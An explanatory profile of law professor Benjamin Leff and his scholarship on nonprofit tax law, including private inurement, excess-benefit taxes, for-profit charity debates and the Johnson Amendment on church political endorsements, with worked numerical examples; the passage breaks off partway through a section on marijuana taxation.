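# Benjamin Moses Leff, scholar of nonprofit and tax law and commentator on OpenAI

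## Who is Benjamin Leff, and what is the law that Leff teaches?

Benjamin Moses Leff, who often signs as Benjamin M. Leff or Ben Leff, is a professor at American University Washington College of Law in Washington, D.C. He teaches federal income tax and the law of nonprofit organizations, and much of his scholarship concerns the rules that keep charities from serving private interests. In December 2023 he began writing about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was founded as a charity.

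### Career

Leff studied religion before he turned to tax law. He took a B.A. at Oberlin College in 1990, spent 1992–93 at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, and earned a master's degree in religious studies at the University of Chicago Divinity School in 1994. By 1997 he had completed the coursework for a doctorate there, but the next degree on his 2025 curriculum vitae is a law degree from Yale in 2000.

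During law school he clerked for a summer for Aharon Barak, then president of the Supreme Court of Israel, and worked briefly in the tax section of Caplin & Drysdale, a Washington firm. After Yale, he clerked for a year for Judge Douglas Woodlock of the federal district court in Boston. From 2001 to 2007, before he taught nonprofit law, Leff was an associate at Vinson & Elkins in Austin, Texas, where he handled tax litigation, tax-exempt finance and the affairs of tax-exempt organizations, the kind of organization he now writes about.

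Leff was a visiting assistant professor at Harvard Law School in 2008–09. American University hired him as an assistant professor in 2009, promoted him to associate professor in 2012 and made him a full professor in 2015. He has since held visiting positions at Oxford (2016–17), George Washington University (fall 2019) and Georgetown (fall 2020). In 2018–19 he chaired the Association of American Law Schools' section on nonprofit and philanthropy law. A 2026 speaker biography from the D.C. Bar lists the same title and teaching subjects as his 2025 vita.

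In *Introducing myself*, a 2016 post for a tax professors' blog, Leff traced his interest in nonprofits to the student cooperative movement at Oberlin in the late 1980s. He became interested in religious organizations and church-state relations as a doctoral student in American religious history at Chicago, and later worked with tax-exempt clients in Texas. His account fits the record fairly well. His 2009 article on churches and political campaigns combines his interest in religion with his work on tax-exempt organizations, and he has sat on the board of the Oberlin Cooperative Education Fund since 2022.

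### The course and the podcast

Leff's nonprofit course gives a good idea of what he considers the core of the field. His fall 2019 syllabus, *Law of Non-Profit Organizations* (Leff, 2019), divides the subject into state law, which governs how directors must behave and how charities may ask for money, and federal tax law, which governs exemption, pay, deals with insiders, commercial activity and politics.

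Students reached directors' duties in the third week. The duty of care requires directors to make decisions with reasonable care, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put personal interests ahead of the charity's. Leff taught these duties through a case then in the news, the New York attorney general's suit against the Donald J. Trump Foundation and its directors. The class read part of the ruling in which the court refused to dismiss the suit. They returned to the case in week twelve, under the topic of politics, with a later ruling and a stipulation between the parties.

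Week seven covered the limits on private gain, explained below. Week ten covered complex commercial transactions and included Revenue Ruling 98-15, in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) set out how it treats joint ventures between nonprofit hospitals and for-profit companies. The last week covered social enterprise, meaning businesses that aim to pursue a social purpose alongside or ahead of profit. Those three weeks covered much of the law that would later be relevant to OpenAI, and Leff wrote the syllabus four years before his first post on the company.

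Leff's other main course, federal income tax, led to a podcast, *Tax Class*. Its premise is that tax law "is not just about numbers" but ties economic life to social policy (Leff, 2024). In each episode he asks another tax professor to explain how they teach one day of the semester. In October 2024, Steven Dean of Boston University discussed the rule that a business may deduct only "ordinary and necessary" expenses. Dean argued that a test of what is ordinary favors common practice and so, by definition, disfavors minorities. Two weeks earlier, John Brooks of Fordham had worked through the cases on whether a gain counts as income before the owner sells the asset.

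### What a charity is

In US tax law, a charity is a nonprofit that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The term is broader than in everyday use and includes organizations with religious, scientific, literary and educational purposes, so a church, a university and a research laboratory can all be charities. A charity pays no federal income tax on income from its charitable work, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. "Social welfare" organizations, which fall under section 501(c)(4), are also exempt from income tax, but their donors generally cannot deduct their gifts.

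To qualify, an organization must pass two tests, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026). The organizational test concerns the founding documents, which must limit the organization to exempt purposes and commit its assets to such a purpose if it dissolves, so that a charity's money stays in charitable use. The operational test concerns what the organization does. Congress wrote that a charity must operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes, but the Treasury reads the word as "primarily" and allows an insubstantial amount of other activity. No bright-line rule defines how much activity counts as insubstantial.

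The code also divides charities into public charities, which get support from many sources, and private foundations, which typically get their money from a few donors. A charity counts as a private foundation until it shows otherwise, and private foundations face stricter rules. The worked example below concerns a public charity.

A charity may make money, even a lot of it, but it may not pay the surplus out to owners or insiders. This rule, called the nondistribution constraint, is the main legal difference between a nonprofit and a business. A charity can still pay staff, suppliers and lenders a fair price. But it has a harder time raising capital, because an investor who can never share in the profits has little reason to invest. In *Tax Planning for Marijuana Dealers*, Leff (2014) proposed that marijuana sellers organize as nonprofits, but conceded that the ban on distributing profits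 might make it harder for them to raise startup money.

Since a charity has no shareholders who can sue when directors misbehave, enforcement falls mostly to public officials. State attorneys general enforce the directors' duties and police the use of charitable assets, as New York's did with the Trump Foundation. The IRS grants and revokes the federal exemption and collects the penalty taxes.

### Private inurement and private benefit

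Two federal rules put the nondistribution constraint into practice, and students tend to confuse them.

Private inurement is the improper enrichment of insiders, the people in a position to influence a charity. The statute bans it by providing that "no part of the net earnings" may go to the benefit of a private shareholder or individual. The IRS and the courts read "net earnings" broadly. The Tax Court found inurement when a psychiatric hospital in Florida sold its facility to its board members for far less than market value, although nobody had received anything resembling a dividend. Insider status depends on influence rather than job title, and the IRS has taken the view that a close professional working relationship can be enough without any formal post.

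However, a person must have influence over a charity to be an insider, and a bad bargain does not create that influence. In *United Cancer Council v. Commissioner* (1999), a federal appeals court refused to treat an outside contractor as an insider merely because the contract was unfavorable to the charity.

Private benefit is an excessive benefit to private parties, whether or not they are insiders. The IRS treats inurement as one form of it, so the separate term matters mainly for outsiders. The ban rests on the requirement that a charity operate for exempt purposes. One of the Treasury's examples is a society for the study of history and immigration whose members all belong to one family and whose research covers only that family's genealogy. In one case, the Tax Court found private benefit in an association that provided burial benefits only to its elderly, dues-paying members. The members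 did not run the association, but it served them rather than the public.

The two bans also differ in strictness. Inurement is unlawful in any amount, at least on paper. Private benefit is lawful if it is incidental, which the IRS judges by weighing its nature and size against the public good the activity achieves. A rule without this allowance would be unworkable, because almost everything a charity does benefits somebody privately, as when a hospital cures a patient. The IRS has sometimes made exceptions even to the inurement ban. It once allowed a nonprofit fair to give its shareholders free passes, partly because the passes helped draw a crowd.

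### What an overpaid chief executive owes

For a long time, the IRS's only real penalty for a public charity that broke these rules was to revoke its exemption. Revocation hurts the charity and the people it serves, while the insider who took the money may keep it. In 1993 the head of the IRS asked Congress for a penalty short of revocation, and in 1996 Congress added section 4958, a set of taxes on "excess benefit transactions". The IRS says in *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions* that it may still revoke the exemption, with or without these taxes.

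The taxes fall on a disqualified person, the tax code's term for someone who can substantially influence a charity. The term also covers certain relatives and entities connected with that person. Chief executives and voting board members qualify because of the powers they hold.

Suppose a public charity pays its chief executive $3 million for a year's work worth $2 million. The excess benefit is $1 million. The executive owes a first tax of 25% of that, or $250,000, and must also "correct" the transaction by returning the $1 million with interest (ignored here). An executive who does both promptly pays $1.25 million and ends up $250,000 worse off than if the charity had paid $2 million.

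If the executive keeps the money, a second tax of 200% applies, bringing the total tax on a $1 million overpayment to $2.25 million. The first tax is fairly clearly a punishment, while the second is meant to make repaying the money cheaper than keeping it. According to the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, the second tax applies only to the part that has not been repaid. An executive who returned $600,000 would therefore owe 200% of the other $400,000, or $800,000, on top of the original $250,000. The deadline for avoiding the second tax is when the IRS formally notifies the executive of the deficiency or assesses the tax, whichever comes first, though the IRS may still cancel it if the executive repays within a further 90-day correction period.

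Board members who knowingly approved the salary face a separate tax of 10% of the excess. That would be $100,000 here, but the law caps the tax at $20,000 per transaction. Liability is joint and several, so the IRS can collect the full amount from any one of them. The cap covers the whole board, so ten members who knowingly approved this salary would owe $20,000 in total. Because the cap applies once the excess passes $200,000, they would owe the same amount on a $10 million overpayment. Congress last raised the cap in 2006, from $10,000, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions*.

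Most directors will not owe even that, because the tax applies only to those who knew the payment was excessive and took part willfully and without reasonable cause. A director who opposed the salary does not owe the tax, nor does one who relied on a reasoned written opinion from a suitable professional after disclosing all the facts. According to the Congressional Research Service, bills introduced in 2014 and 2017 would have stopped such an opinion from being a complete defense by itself. Congress did not enact the change.

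The example also assumes that the work was worth $2 million, a figure the parties would dispute. If a board without conflicts of interest approves the pay in advance, relies on appropriate data and documents its reasons, the law presumes the pay reasonable and the IRS has to prove otherwise. The government can lose its whole case on valuation. In *Caracci v. Commissioner* (2006), which Leff assigned in week seven, a federal appeals court accepted the taxpayers' valuation of the transaction and found no excess benefit. It therefore matters a good deal whether the directors who set the pay are really independent, a question Leff had written about well before OpenAI made it famous.

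The charity owes nothing under section 4958, but it does owe tax under section 4960, which Congress added in 2017. That section taxes the employer at 21% on pay above $1 million, whether or not the pay is fair. The tax is $420,000 on a $3 million salary and would have been $210,000 on the proper $2 million. If the executive never repays, the overpayment costs the charity $1 million in salary and another $210,000 in tax, while the directors who knowingly approved it risk $20,000 between them.

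## What has Leff argued about profit and control in charities?

Because the penalties for directors are so small, the law depends heavily on who the directors are. In his writing on this since 2011, Leff has repeatedly argued that a charity's money is safest with people who cannot profit from how the charity spends it, although his trust in such people has varied.

### Should the IRS require independent boards?

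By 2011 the IRS was asking charities how they governed themselves, a subject traditionally regulated by the states. The Senate Finance Committee had prompted the effort, according to Fishman's *The Federalization of Nonprofit Regulation and Its Discontents* (2011). The IRS issued governance guidelines and added mandatory governance questions to Form 990, the public return charities file each year, while admitting that no statute expressly authorized it to do so.

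In *Federal Regulation of Nonprofit Board Independence* (2011), written for a law journal symposium, Leff considered whether the IRS should make tax exemption depend on having independent directors, meaning board members with no personal financial stake in the board's decisions. James Fishman, a law professor at Pace University, summarized and disputed Leff's argument in the symposium's closing commentary. Fishman cites a slightly different subtitle from the one in Kentucky Law Journal's *Table of Contents for Volume 99, Issue 4* (2011), so he may have been commenting on a draft.

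According to Fishman, Leff thinks the government sometimes has a legitimate interest in board independence, and he looks to independent stakeholders to identify when it does. These stakeholders are presumably people such as outside donors, who care how the charity performs but do not run it. Leff observed that organizations with no meaningful independent stakeholders are a low priority for the states and a high priority for the federal government.

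This is probably because state and federal governments protect different things. Fishman says the states focus more on whether a charity achieves its mission, while the federal government is concerned with whether forgone tax revenue is used properly. If one family supplies all of a charity's money and all of its directors, no outside donor needs the state's protection, but the Treasury has still given up revenue. Leff's "middle way" therefore seems to fall between requiring independent directors at every charity and having no federal rule. The IRS would require them mainly at charities that no outsider already monitors.

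Leff also read the letters in which the IRS had refused exemption. He found that many of the applicants should clearly have been classified as private foundations, which already face stricter rules on dealings with insiders, so for those applicants an independent board was not the only protection.

Fishman was unconvinced that the IRS should be doing any of this. Few states require independent directors, and 70% of nonprofits in a 2007 Urban Institute survey reported difficulty finding new board members. He compared the IRS's suspicion of founder-run boards to "arresting people because they look like troublemakers". That seems a fair complaint about a general presumption, but it applies less to Leff, who would single out charities with no outside stakeholders. Fishman called Leff's distinction useful but noted that neither federal nor state regulators draw it.

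The courts have not settled the matter. *Answer an Important Question*, a guide from the accounting firm GRF, describes a 2013 Tax Court case about an organization whose president was also its secretary, only director and only employee. The court upheld the IRS's refusal of exemption and cited the lack of an independent governing body. Other facts also counted against the organization, so it is unclear how much the lack of an independent board mattered.

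### Why should only nonprofits get the tax break?

In *The Case for For-Profit Charities* (2007), law professors Anup Malani and Eric Posner argued against "coupling", their term for the link between charities' tax benefits and nonprofit status. They wanted for-profit firms that pursue charitable purposes to be able to get the tax benefits too. The title of Leff's 2012 paper reverses theirs, and he later listed them first among the advocates of the position he was answering.

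The proposal has some appeal because an owner who keeps the savings has a good reason to cut waste, and for-profit firms can raise capital more easily. *For Profit Charity*, a skeptical early reply, credited the idea with encouraging nonprofits to use incentive pay to reduce managerial slack, but objected that "for-profit charity" might be unworkable as a category of tax-exempt firm.

Leff's objection starts from agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organization have different interests from the people they serve. Someone who pays for bread for strangers abroad may never learn that it was bad, whereas a shopper would find out by eating it. Henry Hansmann, whose 1980 article shaped this debate, argued that in such cases a provider can skimp on quality and keep the money it saves.

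The government cannot easily measure the quality of the aid either, but it can monitor the money that insiders take out, which is what the nondistribution constraint restricts. If the people in charge cannot keep the savings, they do not have that reason to skimp. Hansmann's theory applies only to goods whose quality is hard to observe. For ordinary goods, Leff (2015), in *Preventing Private Inurement in Tranched Social Enterprises*, accepts the usual view that competition and the chance of profit make providers efficient.

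This explains why donors might prefer nonprofits, but not why only nonprofits should get tax benefits. A donor who trusts a for-profit provider could choose one, and Malani and Posner think the tax code should not discourage that choice. In *The Case Against For-Profit Charity* (2012), Leff answered that the government has agency costs too, because it helps pay for a deductible gift and has trouble finding out what it paid for.

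Suppose, to invent an example, that gifts to a for-profit soup kitchen were deductible. If a donor in the 37% tax bracket gives $1,000 to one next door, the donor contributes $630 and the government contributes the other $370 through the deduction. The donor can visit and check the food, but the government cannot do that at every soup kitchen, so an arrangement that suits the donor may be a bad deal for taxpayers. Leff concludes that the government is justified in limiting the deduction to organizations whose insiders cannot take the profits.

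Hines, Horwitz and Nichols (2010) reached a similar view on administrative grounds in *The Attack on Nonprofit Status*, where they called it "almost impossible" to run a system that ties tax benefits to the amount of public benefit a firm provides. Leff added that critics often misunderstand how much freedom nonprofits already have in setting pay. If he is right, some of the incentives that Malani and Posner wanted are available without changing the law.

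The other side's best reply is probably that the constraint is itself a poor measure of public benefit. As Leff acknowledges, a board that cannot take profits can still waste money. Where results are easy to count, the government could pay for results and ignore the legal form. Leff agrees that a contract can work better than the constraint when the parties can easily measure the benefit, but he suggests in a footnote that such goods would not need subsidized charitable money anyway. That argument looks weak, because vaccinations are easy to count and families who cannot afford them still need somebody to pay.

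A better defense of Leff's position is that the IRS would have to decide which results count and then check every firm's figures. The IRS lost *Caracci* over the value of a single transaction, which is some reason to doubt that it could do this.

There is also evidence that socially useful firms can do without the constraint. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) cites Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit institutions that greatly helped expand access to capital in developing countries. These examples are a real problem for the view that the constraint is essential to good philanthropic work, but they are weaker evidence for extending the deduction, because the government would still need a way to distinguish such firms from businesses that merely look charitable.

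### What happens when a charity invests beside private investors?

Even if a for-profit firm cannot receive deductible gifts, a charity can invest in one. In 2015 Leff examined ventures that raise money in "tranches", classes of investment with different terms. The charity typically accepts more risk or a lower return to attract private investors. Reformers had promoted a new kind of company, the low-profit limited liability company (L3C), partly for this purpose, but Leff found no systematic study of how the ban on private inurement applied to such ventures.

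Leff analyzed an imaginary "Cookstove Project" in Mozambique, where poor households cook on charcoal stoves that damage their health and use up forests. The project would sell cleaner ethanol stoves at a subsidized price and build a business selling the fuel. Donors might pay for the stoves and investors for the fuel supply, but each group needs the other because the stoves are useless without ethanol. In Leff's version, an "Earth Charity" takes the low-return tranche and private investors take the one with higher returns.

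In an example with invented numbers, a venture needs $10 million, and a charity and a group of private investors each put in half. A fair market return for the risk is 8% a year, but the charity agrees to take only 2%, and the private investors receive whatever profit is left.

| Arrangement | Yearly profit | Charity receives | Private investors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms, stoves at full price | $800,000 | $400,000 (8%) | $400,000 (8%) |
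| Charity accepts 2%, stoves at full price | $800,000 | $100,000 (2%) | $700,000 (14%) |
| Charity accepts 2%, stoves at a discount | $500,000 | $100,000 (2%) | $400,000 (8%) |

The charity gives up $300,000 a year by accepting a 2% return. If the venture sells stoves at a discount, that money reaches the households who buy them, and the private investors earn only the market return. If it charges full price, the whole $300,000 goes to the private investors. Leff calls this danger the "subsidy problem".

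Suppose that one of the charity's directors owns a fifth of the private stake, an investment of $1 million. On equal terms the director would earn $80,000 a year. If the charity accepts a 2% return and the stoves stay at full price, the director earns $140,000. The director therefore has a personal reason to vote for terms that favor the private investors and to care less about lowering the price of the stoves.

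In practice nobody would know that 8% was the right figure. A market return depends on the risk, which is hard to judge in a new venture, and Leff points out that loans present the same problem. In a 1976 case, the Tax Court held that a nonprofit hospital association had lent money below the market rate, although the loans paid about as much as its bank deposits. The loans were much riskier, so the rate should have been higher.

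The existing rules clearly cover only some of these deals. A venture itself becomes a disqualified person if the charity's disqualified persons hold more than 35% of it, but the director in the example receives only 17.5% of the profits. Leff thinks the IRS could still treat the director's return as an excess benefit and the investors could argue that the stoves had "used up" the subsidy, though neither side could easily prove its case.

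Leff proposes a safeguard that avoids the valuation. The IRS would presume an excess benefit whenever a charity subsidizes a private tranche, and would bar the charity's disqualified persons from investing in that tranche. The Earth Charity's founder, its president's sister and a major donor could not invest. An entrepreneur with no such tie to the charity could run the Cookstove Project, own part of it and take a share of the profits as pay. The drawback for founders is that they could not both control the charity and own part of the business.

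Leff would relax the law on private benefit in return. He thinks a generous return to outsiders should not by itself endanger the charity's exemption if no insider stands to gain. When the investment is a small part of the charity's work, he would also not require the charity to have formal control of the venture, and would let it choose other protections, such as a contract or outside certification.

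He also saw an advantage for ordinary investors. A small investor interested in clean stoves cannot investigate a company in Mozambique, but can take some comfort if an independent charity has investigated it and invested. This helps only if the investor shares the charity's social aims and has no cheaper way to check the results. Leff was "somewhat skeptical" that legal reform of this kind would produce large social benefits, though he wanted the law to allow experiments.

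### Philanthropy law and donor-advised funds

Leff returned to the theory in a 2018 handbook chapter, *Some Implications of the Agency-Cost Theory of the Nonprofit Firm*, which he had presented at a Notre Dame symposium the year before. The title uses "agency-cost theory", which is slightly more precise than the usual label, "agency theory", which he had already said might not be the best term.

Leff's 2015 article contains one possible answer to the title of his next piece on the subject, *What Is Lost When Philanthropy Avoids Philanthropy Law?* (2019). He warned that if charity law became too restrictive or confusing, social enterprises would raise money without charities. They would escape the ban on inurement but lose a credible way to show that somebody independent had approved the deal.

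Leff's work on donor-advised funds concerns another way around the rules. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when giving the money and can recommend later where it goes. Leff gave a talk in 2009 comparing the agency costs of these funds and private foundations, and three talks in 2024 titled "Getting DAF Regulation Right". His 2025 CV lists an article, *Closing the Public Support Test Loophole for Donor-Advised Funds*, as forthcoming that year.

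A charity can avoid the private foundation rules by passing the public support test. A very large gift from one person counts only in part, because one wealthy donor does not represent the public. But a grant from another public charity generally counts in full, and the organizations that run donor-advised funds are usually public charities. A donor can therefore give through a fund to a charity that depends almost entirely on that donor, and the charity can report the money as public support. This appears to be the loophole in Leff's title. The test roughly measures whether outsiders have a stake in a charity, which was also his concern in 2011.

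### How far can independent directors be trusted?

These works all treat personal profit as the main danger, but they rely on independent directors in different ways. In 2011, by Fishman's account, Leff saw an independent board as a remedy for charities that lacked outside stakeholders. By 2015 he regarded independence as a reason for the IRS not to intervene. He wrote that the law of charities rests on "a calculated guess" that people who do not stand to profit are the best agents for a social mission.

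Fishman's most serious objection is that the guess lacks evidence. Studies of for-profit companies had found little correlation between board independence and the value of the firm, and he knew of no studies on whether good governance helps nonprofits achieve their missions. He also quoted Daniel Kurtz, a lawyer with long experience of nonprofits, as saying that charity boards viewed probing questions as "simply bad manners". Leff's theory predicts less diversion of money rather than higher profits, so the corporate studies don't test it directly. Kurtz's remark is harder to answer, because a director with nothing to gain may also have little reason to pay attention.

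Leff acknowledged that a charity still faces some legal risk when it deals with an independent partner. The judge in *United Cancer Council* had suggested that a charity might violate the private benefit rule by carelessly giving away its assets, even to an outsider. Leff opposed using the rule that way because charities could then never be sure a deal was safe and would have less reason to choose independent partners.

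Leff considered a version of the cookstove story in which the private investors double their money but the ethanol does more harm to the climate than the charcoal it replaced. The Earth Charity's directors had neglected to forbid clearing forests to grow crops for the fuel. Even then, Leff would not have the IRS police the terms of the deal, provided that no insider had invested.

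## What has Leff argued about churches in politics and about tax policy?

Charity law also keeps tax-deductible money out of election campaigns, and Leff has written about this restriction since his first major article. A charity may not "participate in, or intervene in" a campaign for or against a candidate for public office. The rule is called the Johnson Amendment because Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added it to the tax code in 1954. Any charity that breaks it, including a church, can lose its tax exemption.

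Leff looked back on this work in *Religion, Politics, the Constitution, and Cost-Sharing Accounting*, published by Canopy Forum in December 2025. He heard a paper on the amendment while he was a practicing lawyer, then spent a year working on an article. He writes that the article satisfied almost none of its "twelve or thirteen" readers but won him a teaching fellowship.

### Why can't a pastor endorse a candidate from the pulpit?

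President Trump promised in 2017 to "totally destroy" the Johnson Amendment, but Leff pointed out in *Trump's Johnson Amendment Executive Order Does Not Say What He Said* that the order Trump then signed did not do that.

In an earlier post, Leff gave an example of what repeal would allow. His own university could set up a fund for alumni who supported Kamala Harris for president, passing $60 of each $100 gift to her campaign and keeping $40 for scholarships. After the deduction, the gift would cost a donor in the top bracket (then 39.6%) about $60, the same as giving $60 directly to the campaign. The government would in effect have paid for the scholarships. Only about 10% of taxpayers itemize their deductions, and they are mostly the richest, so the subsidy would increase the political influence of people who already have a lot of it. Tax lawyers call the goal of preventing such subsidies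 "nonsubvention".

The amendment's effect on speech is a harder question. Under a 2007 IRS ruling, a pastor may preach about abortion, invite candidates to church if the church does not favor one of them, and endorse a candidate as a private citizen. But if the pastor favors a candidate during a service or in a church publication, the IRS attributes the view to the church and treats it as a violation. In *Fixing the Johnson Amendment Without Totally Destroying It*, Leff (2020) conceded that this is arguably the best reading of the statute's words, but he thinks it is unconstitutional.

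Leff reads the Supreme Court's decision in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983) to mean that the government may refuse to pay for a charity's political speech, but may not require the charity to give up that speech in return for the exemption. This is his answer to a popular defense of the rule, which holds that nobody has to be a charity, so a church that wants to endorse candidates can give up the tax benefits. In *Regan*, the Court upheld limits on lobbying by charities, but it noted that a charity could still lobby through an affiliate that did not take deductible gifts. Justice Blackmun, concurring, added that the charity must be free to control the affiliate and to have it speak explicitly on the charity's behalf.

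The leading case on churches in political campaigns is *Branch Ministries v. Rossotti* (2000). Four days before the 1992 election, a church ran a newspaper advertisement against Bill Clinton and asked in it for tax-deductible gifts to pay for the ad. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the loss of the church's tax exemption, partly because the church could have spoken through an affiliate.

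Leff doubts that the IRS would have let the church speak through an affiliate. If the affiliate says "the church opposes Clinton", the statement appears to count as the church's under the 2007 ruling, no matter who paid for it. IRS training material from 1999 went further and counted the directors' time as an asset of the charity, so a board that merely met to choose a candidate might break the rule. In a 2016 post, Leff admitted that the appeals court "seems to disagree with me", since it had assumed that the church could use an affiliate. However, the church had never tried to, so the court did not have to decide how the arrangement would work.

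### What does a free endorsement cost?

The Free Speech Fairness Act, a bill that Republicans have introduced repeatedly, would let any charity endorse candidates in the ordinary course of its work if the extra expense was negligible. The bill is based on the idea that an endorsement in a sermon costs nothing, because the pastor would have preached that day anyway.

Leff thinks this measures the wrong cost. An environmental group that adds an endorsement to its monthly newsletter spends nothing more on paper or postage. But it used years of deductible gifts to build its mailing list, and the same gifts paid for the reputation that makes readers care about the endorsement.

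His 2009 article, *"Sit Down and Count the Cost"*, proposed that a charity could endorse a candidate if somebody reimbursed the full cost with money for which nobody had taken a tax deduction. To include overhead in that cost, the charity could calculate a share by any reasonable method or count 10% of its operating costs for the year. By 2020, Leff no longer thought the scheme workable, though he still accepted its reasoning. He proposed replacing the reimbursement with a 21% tax on the same 10% of operating costs.

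Suppose that a church costs $500,000 a year to run and its pastor endorses a candidate in one sermon.

| Rule | Cost counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IRS ruling of 2007 | Not relevant | Violation; the church could lose its exemption |
| Free Speech Fairness Act | About $0 | No payment |
| Leff's 2009 proposal | $50,000 plus part of the pastor's salary | Somebody reimburses the church from money that nobody deducted |
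| Leff's 2020 proposal | $50,000 | The church pays $10,500 in tax |

The 2020 tax applies only to speech that needs no extra spending. If the church used its own money to advertise the endorsement, it would lose its exemption, as it would today. The cost-based rule therefore taxes the church for speaking but bars it from spending any tax-deductible donations on the campaign.

Leff admits his numbers are rough. He used the corporate tax rate of 21% but would also accept the top individual rate of 37%, which would raise the church's bill to $18,500. He called the 10% "somewhat arbitrary". At a church where hardly anyone itemizes, either rate would probably recover more than the donors saved in tax.

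A bigger problem is that the tax does not depend on how much the charity says. After paying once, the pastor could endorse candidates every Sunday for the rest of the year, while a university with costs of $1 billion would owe $21 million for a single endorsement. Leff objects to rival plans that would end the deduction for all gifts to a charity that endorsed a candidate, because the penalty would be out of proportion to the speech. His own tax seems open to the same objection, though to a lesser degree.

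Samuel Brunson, a law professor, proposed what may be the best of the rival plans, which would reduce donors' deductions according to the size of the audience. If 100 people heard the sermon and 200 gave to the church that year, each donor would lose half the deduction. Leff liked the idea of a charge that didn't depend on the extra cost of the speech, but pointed out that a charity could tell one person, who could then tell millions online.

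Leff would also require charities to disclose their political activity and to get approval for it from their boards, and perhaps from members or donors. He wants these rules because of an agency problem that is also a recurring theme in his work on profit. A pastor who endorses a candidate may be using the church's reputation to promote a personal opinion. In Leff's view, the Constitution gives the pastor no right to do that in the church's name.

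Leff's view of the Republican bill has changed more than his theory has. In early 2017 he called the bill "relatively sensible" and noted that he had supported it as an adequate solution. Three years later he predicted that such a law would almost certainly cause a "massive distortion" of campaign finance.

### Who pays for the website?

In March 2024, a campus free-speech group known as SAFE SPACE took the IRS to Tax Court after the agency had not acted on the group's application for charity status within 270 days. The group had disclosed that it planned to endorse candidates on its website. It argued that the endorsements would cost nothing because it would pay a flat fee for the site with or without them.

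In *Challenging the Johnson Amendment*, Leff (2024) agreed that the group had a right to endorse candidates, but not that it could do so on its own website. He reasoned that if adding a political message to an existing page is free, so is adding one to a television campaign that a charity has already bought to educate the public. He thought a court that accepted the argument for using the website would practically repeal the amendment.

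He described a pair of organizations that would do the same thing lawfully, at least on his reading of the Constitution:

1. A charity, the "Nonprofit Education Project", sets up a social welfare organization, the "Nonprofit Education Fund", and appoints its directors.
2. The fund raises money that donors cannot deduct and pays for the whole website, including a page called "The Charity's Corner".
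3. The charity's board meets, discusses the candidates and votes to endorse one.
4. A director hands the fund a piece of paper with the resolution on it.
5. The fund posts the endorsement on that page and says that it comes from the charity.

Leff had wanted to create the two organizations, and made hats labeled "501(c)(3)" and "501(c)(4)" so that directors would know which organization's meeting they were in. His friends persuaded him that it might look like a stunt.

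Leff acknowledged in a footnote that the statute's wording poses a problem for the plan. The statute forbids "publishing or distributing" statements, so the plan works only if handing over the paper counts as neither. SAFE SPACE also said that running a second organization would be an insurmountable burden for a small group. Leff replied that the paperwork takes a few hours and setting up a Venmo account takes ten minutes. He had been more sympathetic in 2020, when he wrote that the burden was "not trivial" because a social welfare organization must also do enough social welfare work to qualify.

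The structure doesn't help much with sermons, either, because an affiliate can buy a web page but can't easily rent the pulpit during a service. Leff's 2020 tax proposal is more complete than his 2024 structure because the tax would cover sermons.

### What happened to the churches' case in Texas?

Two churches and two religious nonprofits sued the IRS in August 2024. The government first defended the amendment, but under the new administration it joined the plaintiffs in July 2025 in asking a federal court in Texas to approve a settlement. The settlement would have stopped the IRS from enforcing the amendment against the two churches over what they told their congregations in connection with religious services.

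In the Canopy Forum primer, Leff criticized this on two grounds. Secular charities would get no such freedom, although they too can give their members a sense of meaning, and he thought favoring churches probably violated the constitutional ban on establishing religion. He also doubted that the limit to internal communications would hold. Some churches stream their services to thousands of people, and he wondered what would stop one from paying to show an excerpt during the Super Bowl. The IRS might say this went too far, but it would need detailed rules and the will to enforce them.

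The court did not decide these questions. It dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on March 31, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). Federal law generally bars courts from blocking the collection of a tax in advance, and the judge held that this bar covers a promise not to enforce a condition of tax exemption. A church that loses its exemption can sue afterwards, or an organization can ask a court to rule on its status. Leff had recommended asking for such a ruling in 2016, when he called it "disingenuous" for activists to complain that the IRS would not let them into court. SAFE SPACE did ask for one, but the Tax Court temporarily dismissed its case so that the two sides could complete the record at the IRS.

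The plaintiffs appealed, and in September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting them, according to Christianity Daily's *DOJ Defends IRS Agreement Limiting Johnson Amendment Enforcement for Churches*. The Treasury and the IRS have announced plans for new guidance for religious organizations. They already hold that genuine internal communications on matters of faith, made through a church's customary channels, do not break the law. The churches may therefore get most of what they wanted without a judgment.

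It is unclear how much will change in practice. Hamill (2026), in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?*, observed that the IRS is not litigating these cases. In a Lifeway Research survey, 93% of Protestant pastors said they would not endorse candidates from the pulpit (Christianity Daily, *More Than 9 in 10 Protestant Pastors Reject Political Endorsements*, 2026). That supports Leff's claim that the speech problem concerns a small minority of churches, but even a small minority could channel a lot of campaign money.

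### Is a tax exemption really a subsidy?

Leff's approach assumes that tax exemption is a subsidy. Obadia denies this in *Solving One Problem, Creating Another*, a 2026 student note from Columbia Law School. She relies on *Walz v. Tax Commission* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that a government that exempts a church from tax does not give it money but refrains from taking some. If that is right, the Johnson Amendment is a penalty on speech and needs a much stronger justification. In *Regan*, the Court did call exemptions and deductions "a form of subsidy", but Obadia argues that the remark did not affect the outcome.

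That last step is hard to accept. The Court upheld the lobbying limits because Congress had chosen not to subsidize lobbying, so the remark looks like part of the reasoning. The disagreement also matters less for policy than one would expect, because Obadia's proposal is fairly close to Leff's. It would let all charities keep their status, but would tax their campaign spending and require disclosure.

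Roger Colinvaux, a law professor, objects that the complete ban is constitutional and should stay, because any exception for "no-cost" speech would become an enormous loophole and draw charities into party politics. Leff shares his concern about money, but replies that a court may strike down the ban or Congress may loosen it, and that a careful exception written in advance would do less damage than a careless one.

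### Marijuana and section 280E

Leff's articles on marijuana also use exempt organizations to get around Section 280E of the tax code. That section denies deductions to any business that sells drugs in Schedule I or II, the most restricted federal categories, even if state law allows the sale. The seller can subtract what it paid for the goods, but not rent or wages.

For example, a shop with sales of $1 million might spend $600,000 on marijuana and $300,000 on rent and staff. Its real profit is $100,000, but it pays tax on $400,000. At the 21% corporate rate it owes $84,000 and keeps $16,000.

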